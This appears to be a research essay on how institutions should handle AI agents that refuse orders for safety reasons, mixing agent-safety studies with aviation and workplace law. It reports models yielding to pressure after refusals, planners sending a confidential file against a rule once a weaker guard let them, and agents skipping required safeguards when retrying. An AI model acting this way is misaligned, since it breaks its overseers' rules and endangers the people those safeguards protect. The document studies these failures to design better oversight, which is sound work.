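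*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful requests, which the models should have refused. They received the requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Each model changed its decision at least once on 18 to 28% of the requests, though some of these changes were only between refusing and giving a partial answer. Decisions were least stable for requests for copyrighted text, where the harm is debatable, and most stable for requests about self-harm. Repeating an order is therefore probably most dangerous when the agent is already in doubt, as when a truck detects only part of the cyclist.

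Pressure may also change an agent's answer, which the calculation leaves out. In *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user responded to refusals by changing its approach, for instance by claiming to have permission. The rate at which models ended up doing something forbidden was 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58% for Mistral Large 3. These figures are preliminary and cover many kinds of attack, not only pressure after a refusal. They also concern a determined adversary rather than an institution that repeats its request, though an institution that responds to a refusal with growing urgency is using one of the same methods.

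### New information, or an override

Repeated checks can be useful if the truck combines their results before it moves. Suppose each check of a blocked road has an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding it clear. A truck that moves at the first clear result has a 27% chance of moving by mistake within three checks. If it moves only when at least two of the three results are clear, the chance is 2.8%. Repeating an order raises the risk in the same way as moving at the first clear result, because the controller stops asking once the truck obeys.

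A retry after a refusal should therefore contain new information or follow a change in the conditions. The controller might report that the cyclist has passed, stop the traffic in the next lane, permit the truck to cross a solid line or give it more time. The change has to address the truck's reason for refusing, so a larger fine isn't enough, because it doesn't make the space beside the truck any safer. Resending an order after a radio fault fits this rule, because the order is new to a truck that never received it.

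Designers can also apply the rule to the truck, so that it keeps refusing until its sensors or a relevant message indicate that the danger has passed. Repeating the same order would then have no effect. But a truck that had mistaken a signpost for a cyclist would also keep refusing. Asking it to check again with another sensor would be better than ordering it to move again.

A retry leaves the decision with the agent, whereas an override requires it to comply, and only someone with the authority and liability described earlier may issue one. An institution that repeats an order until the agent complies gets the result of an override without anyone taking responsibility for it. The record should therefore include every attempt and what had changed since the previous one, so that reviewers can see any refusals that came before the agent obeyed.

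### What agents do after a block

POLIS, a research programme on institutions for AI agents, has produced some evidence about what agents do when an institution stops them and lets them choose again. Its first results appear in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026).

In the delegation experiment, a language model plans a task that involves a confidential file belonging to an organisation called Alpha. A specialist at Alpha can do the work, but the planner gets a higher payoff for giving the work to a specialist at another organisation, Beta. A rule forbids sending the file to Beta unless Alpha approves or has authorised the removal of sensitive content. The planner may take up to six actions, and ordinary software determines their effects.

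Abdullah X made the forbidden route more tempting by lowering the payoff for using Alpha's own specialist from 10 to 8, 5 and finally 2, while keeping the payoff for using Beta without approval at 10. The planner could instead ask for approval and then use Beta for a payoff of 9, so complying never reduced the payoff by more than 1.

The main study compared six arrangements over 384 episodes each. In one, the planner received no rule about Beta. In three, it received written rules of varying detail. The other two used guards, which are programs that blocked forbidden actions. The study tested four models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2, all older or smaller than the leading models of 2026.

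One guard checked the original permission attached to the file, while the other relied on a working record of permissions, which could stop matching the original as the work went on. After a block, the planner kept control and could choose another action.

| Episodes with at least one block | Guard with the original permission | Guard with the working record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total | 51 | 32 |
| Completed without a violation | 44 | 22 |
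| Later ended in a violation | 0 | 8 |
| Not completed | 7 | 2 |

Most planners found a permitted route after the guard blocked the forbidden one, but the safety of a retry depends on how well the guard checks it. With the weaker guard, 30 of 32 blocked episodes ended with the task complete, but 8 of those 30 broke the rule. Someone who counted only finished tasks would miss these violations and prefer the weaker guard.

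One of the three written rules, like the better guard, led to no violations. It stated that summarising, translating or relabelling the file does not lift the restriction, and the planners given this rule never even attempted a violation. Another detailed rule, which added the file's original permission, still led to 7 violations. A well-explained order can therefore make retries unnecessary, though more detail doesn't guarantee this.

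The results apply only indirectly to the truck. The guards blocked forbidden actions, and the study did not test refused obligations, so it includes no case where someone asked the planner again after a justified refusal. The planner made its second attempt on its own initiative after learning that one route was closed, which is closer to a retry with new information than to a repeated order. Abdullah X describes the environments as synthetic and intentionally small, and only one model made decisions in each delegation episode.

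### Keeping the safety conditions on the next attempt

An agent that retries a task may finish it by skipping a safeguard. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that handle files, uploads and databases. In one example, an agent has to scan a report for sensitive information before uploading it. If the scanner is unavailable, the agent could use a different scanner, which preserves the protection, or upload the report without a scan.

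They call their principle "obligation preservation under replanning". An agent may replace one route with another, but the new route must still meet every safety condition that applies to its effects. The same conditions apply to the upload whichever tool performs it. The truck must leave the cyclist unharmed whether it clears the lane by moving right, pulling forward or mounting the kerb.

Ma and colleagues ran seven models on 12 kinds of task and made some operations fail. Agents dropped a protection afterwards in 41 of 249 runs when the failures affected the protective step, and in 9 of 247 when the failures were random. In 39 of these 50 runs, the agent still completed the task, so checking only the result would have missed the problem.

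The agents also skipped a required protection in 84 of 251 runs with no faults, so failures were not the only cause. GPT-4.1 mini often worked without protection from the start, while DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 runs with targeted faults.

In a further experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped a protection in 7 of 36 runs when the protective step could fail once, and in 20 of 36 when it could fail three times. Qwen Plus showed no such increase. An institution that tells an agent to keep trying should therefore check whether the agent still meets the same conditions on its third attempt as on its first.

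The proposed remedy, ARGUS, keeps the safety conditions outside the agent's plan and checks them immediately before each action takes effect. In a separate test of 864 scheduled runs, there were 97 losses of protection in the 288 runs without ARGUS and none in the 576 runs with it. A correctly built barrier should achieve this, so the number of tasks the agents could still finish is more informative.

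With blocking alone, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks under faults, compared with 21 of 33 when ARGUS also explained what was missing and how to obtain it. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while DeepSeek V4 Pro gained little because it already did well with blocking alone. An agent that is blocked without an explanation may not find the permitted route, and a controller similarly can't choose a useful retry if the agent doesn't explain its refusal.

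Permission can also expire between planning and action. In 112 scripted cases where an agent's authority was out of date, a system that rechecked authority at the moment of action rejected every action, while a version without that check rejected none. The truck needs a similar check at second 14, because another cyclist could enter the space after the controller's camera shows it clear and before the truck turns its wheels.

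### Penalty or retry

No published experiment appears to directly compare penalising an agent with asking it again after a justified refusal. POLIS had no penalties, and the firms in the Cournot experiment had no good reasons for their breaches. A useful comparison would give agents a mixture of safe and dangerous orders, then respond to refusals with a fine, the same order again or the order with new information. It would need to measure harm, unfinished tasks and whether agents became less willing to refuse later.

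Until someone runs such a test, it seems sensible to use retries for unfinished tasks and penalties for agents without a good reason. But using both can create bad incentives. In the earlier model of fines, the institution rejected a tenth of true reasons, so with a fine of 20, an honest refusal cost the truck's owner 2 on average. That was less than the 15 units of harm it avoided. If the controller repeated the order and counted every refusal as a new breach, eight refusals would cost 16 on average, and an owner who compared the two figures would do better by letting the truck hit the cyclist. The institution should therefore count all refusals of the same order for the same reason as one.

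## How aviation and workplace law treat a safety refusal

Regulators and courts have long dealt with people who refuse instructions for safety reasons. In the United States, separate rules cover pilots who depart from a controller's instructions and workers who refuse dangerous work.

### When a pilot may depart from a clearance

A clearance is an air traffic controller's authorisation to fly under stated conditions, such as a particular route and altitude. The US federal regulation *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (eCFR) lets a pilot deviate from a clearance when the controller has amended it, when there is an emergency, or when responding to a resolution advisory. A resolution advisory is an instruction from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, to climb, descend or avoid doing either. A pilot who deviates because of an emergency or an advisory must notify the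 controller as soon as possible.

A companion rule, eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, makes the pilot the final authority on operating the aircraft. If an emergency in flight needs immediate action, the pilot may break any rule in that part of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, can ask for a written report afterwards. If controllers give an aircraft priority in an emergency, they can ask for a detailed report within 48 hours, even if the pilot broke no rule.

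The exemption for advisories came later than the one for emergencies. The airlines' trade association asked for it in 1989, arguing that TCAS was an advisory system, not an emergency one (Federal Register, 1995). A separate exemption makes review easier because investigators can establish whether an advisory sounded without deciding whether the situation was an emergency.

A pilot who has time should object to an unsafe clearance before deviating from it. The FAA's *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, part of its manual for pilots, makes pilots responsible for requesting an amended clearance if the original would endanger the aircraft. Controllers can't stop work to explain their instructions, so a pilot who wants an explanation has to phone or write later.

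These exceptions are part of the rules, so a pilot who uses one properly commits no violation. Such exceptions can keep justified refusals off the record, but aviation largely avoids this by making notification a separate duty. A junction institution could likewise exempt the truck beside the cyclist from the order to move but require it to report her presence.

### From the alert back to the clearance

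FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) sets out the procedure for crews and controllers:

| Stage | Crew | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic advisory | Looks for the other aircraft but keeps to the clearance | Continues as normal |
| Resolution advisory | Follows it immediately, even against the controller's instructions | Doesn't know about it until the crew reports it |
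| Notification | Reports "TCAS RA" by radio | Must not give instructions that contradict the advisory |
| "Clear of conflict" | Returns to the clearance, or follows an amended one, and tells the controller | Takes back responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart from others |
| Review | Makes any reports that the rules require | Completes an occurrence report where required |

Crews have little time for discussion. At high altitude, the traffic advisory comes about 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, and the resolution advisory about 35 seconds before, according to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The designers of TCAS assumed that a crew told to climb or descend would reach 1,500 feet per minute within five seconds. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate the advisories so that one climbs while the other descends.

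The exemption covers only the manoeuvre that the advisory requires. A crew that has to climb should still make the turn in its clearance if it can. Warnings about a stall, windshear or the ground take priority over the advisory. The FAA advises crews to follow an advisory even if it seems unnecessary, because the crew may be unable to judge the threat in time.

Once the crew begins the manoeuvre, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others. The controller becomes responsible again when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude. A junction institution needs a similar rule for who keeps other traffic clear of a truck that has refused to move.

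To recover, the crew returns to its old clearance unless the controller has issued a new one, whereas the truck in the earlier timeline waits for the controller to ask again.

Crews flying under instrument rules must report to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) if they had to follow a TCAS advisory to avert a substantial risk of collision. The FAA will not start enforcement action solely because of a TCAS event if the required equipment was working, the crew had otherwise complied with the controller, and the crew had completed any required training. Investigators can check these conditions without determining whether the aircraft would have collided. A software institution could similarly check both a truck's reason for refusing and whether it had an approved, recently tested sensor.

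### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the German accident investigation bureau's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the controller in Zurich noticed the conflict too late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system (TCAS) advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

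According to the FAA account, the Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system said "climb", and the commander replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The controller, who did not know about either advisory, then repeated his instruction. The Boeing's crew fulfilled its duty to notify by reporting its descent 23 seconds after its advisory, but the controller missed the report because of overlapping radio calls.

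Either source of instructions could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. The BFU found that the controller's instruction would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed at its altitude. According to the FAA, the aircraft would also have missed each other if both crews had followed their TCAS advisories. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS. Similarly, two trucks could move into the same space at a junction if one put the controller's orders above its own sensors and the other did the reverse, even if each rule were reasonable on its own.

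The two crews had different instructions about whether a controller or a TCAS advisory took priority. The Tupolev's flight manual described obeying the controller as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide to TCAS called the system a backup to air traffic control, but also told pilots to follow advisories that contradicted a controller. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on FAA guidance, which clearly put the advisory first.

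A clear priority would not have fixed everything that went wrong that night. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system, and the backup telephone system was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich.

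A near-collision in Japan had shown the same problem 17 months earlier. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew kept descending after TCAS advised them to climb, while the other aircraft descended as its own TCAS advised. The crews could see each other and avoided a collision, but the 747's sudden manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation standards, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

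In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller says, unless doing so would be too dangerous. ICAO strengthened its procedures on following advisories and never manoeuvring against them, with effect from November 2003. A new version of TCAS, published in 2008, could reverse its advisories in more situations where two aircraft were climbing or descending together. It also replaced the advisory "Adjust vertical speed", which some pilots had followed in the wrong direction, with "Level off".

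The US system still has two weaknesses. The eCFR rule permits a pilot to follow an advisory but does not require it, and the FAA guidance that recommends doing so is not legally binding. The BFU had also recommended developing a way to send advisories to controllers automatically, but in 2024 the FAA was still warning that controllers don't automatically receive them. An automatic report would be much easier to arrange for software agents, and the institution should not rely on a busy agent to send one.

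### Reporting without a penalty

Pilots also break rules by mistake, and the regulator may never find out unless they report it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected such reports since the 1970s. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, receives the reports and removes the names. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement action unless they concern a crime or an accident. NASA sends the pilot a dated receipt as proof that the report was on time.

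A report does not cancel the violation. If the FAA learns of it from another source, it can still record a finding against the pilot, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
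- The pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot became aware of it or should have done.

This resembles the waiver described earlier, but it protects different people. The waiver would not cover a pilot who breaks a rule to deal with an emergency, because the violation is deliberate. That pilot has to rely on the emergency exemption, and may have no protection from a penalty if the FAA decides there was no emergency.

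Even an unintended violation may not qualify for the waiver. Shackelford's *Proving inadvertence to support an ASRP waiver of sanction*, a law firm's article, describes a case in which the NTSB upheld a finding that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent. An institution that copied only this waiver might protect a truck that overlooked an order and penalise the one that stayed put to protect a cyclist.

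The evidence that protection increases reporting is limited. The FAA expected anonymity to produce more reports, but its circular gives no before-and-after figures. Danish air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the year after a new law protected them from punishment, up from 15 the year before, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network. But the law also made reporting compulsory, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection.

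### Refusing dangerous work

*Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980) is the leading US case on refusing dangerous work. At a Whirlpool factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to walk on a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. In June 1974, one of them fell through it and died. Two others complained to managers and asked how to contact government safety inspectors. When a foreman ordered them onto the screen the next day, they refused. The company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of their shift and put written reprimands in their files.

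The Occupational Safety and Health Act bans employers from discriminating against workers who exercise their rights under the Act. It does not explicitly give workers a right to refuse a task, but a regulation issued by the Secretary of Labor protects a refusal if:

- the worker refuses in good faith and has no reasonable alternative;
- a reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there was a real danger of death or serious injury;
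- there is too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels, such as an inspection;
- the worker has, where possible, asked the employer to correct the danger and been unable to get it corrected.

Whirlpool argued that the regulation went beyond the Act. Congress had considered and dropped a proposal that critics called "strike with pay", which would have let workers stay away from certain hazards without losing wages. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation. It reasoned that Congress had wanted to prevent deaths and injuries, and that the regulation differed from the dropped proposal because it did not require employers to pay workers for the time they refused to work.

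The Court therefore treated discipline and pay separately. An employer may not punish a worker for a protected refusal, but the regulation does not require the employer to pay for the work not done. Withholding pay could still be discriminatory if the employer treated the worker less favourably than others in a similar position, for example by paying everyone else whose work was interrupted. This resembles the earlier distinction between a fine and compensation without fault.

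Withholding pay also gives workers less reason to invent a danger to get a few paid hours off. But it discourages some honest refusals too, because a worker who can't afford to lose six hours' wages may take the risk. At the junction, an institution could withhold the truck's bonus for clearing the lane on time but not fine it. This would not stop the truck with the delivery slot from lying, because its gain comes from the delivery, not the institution.

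The conditions require that a reasonable person would believe the danger was real, even if it was not. They therefore protect a worker who makes a reasonable mistake, but the worker risks discipline or dismissal if a court later finds the refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. The same standard would excuse the truck for mistaking a signpost for a cyclist in thick fog, but probably not for making that mistake every day in clear weather.

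### Where the comparison with software is weak

Pilots and workers usually share the danger they report. A pilot may die by ignoring a real collision risk, or by inventing an emergency and leaving a safe route. A truck's software loses nothing if the truck hits a cyclist, unless its designers or owner have given it a reason to avoid her. The workplace regulation fits the truck particularly badly because it protects workers who refuse to endanger themselves, while the truck refuses to endanger someone else. The pilot's emergency authority is a better model because it applies no matter who is in danger.

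A pilot's certificate also takes years to earn, and the FAA can suspend it, so lying about an emergency could end a career. An institution can threaten to exclude a truck, but this matters only to its owner, who may have other trucks. Training differs as well. After Überlingen, regulators had to persuade thousands of pilots to follow advisories, but a truck company can give its whole fleet a new priority rule in one update. But if the new rule is wrong, every truck will make the same mistake.

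Serious aviation incidents are rare enough to investigate closely. The BFU spent almost two years investigating the Überlingen collision, using cockpit recordings, radar data and interviews. When deciding on a penalty, the FAA considers ten factors, including the person's experience and attitude. If a network of junctions had 200 refusals a day and each took an hour to review, the reviews would require 25 people working eight-hour days. Software would have to decide most cases, while human investigators handled injuries, appeals and a random sample of the rest.
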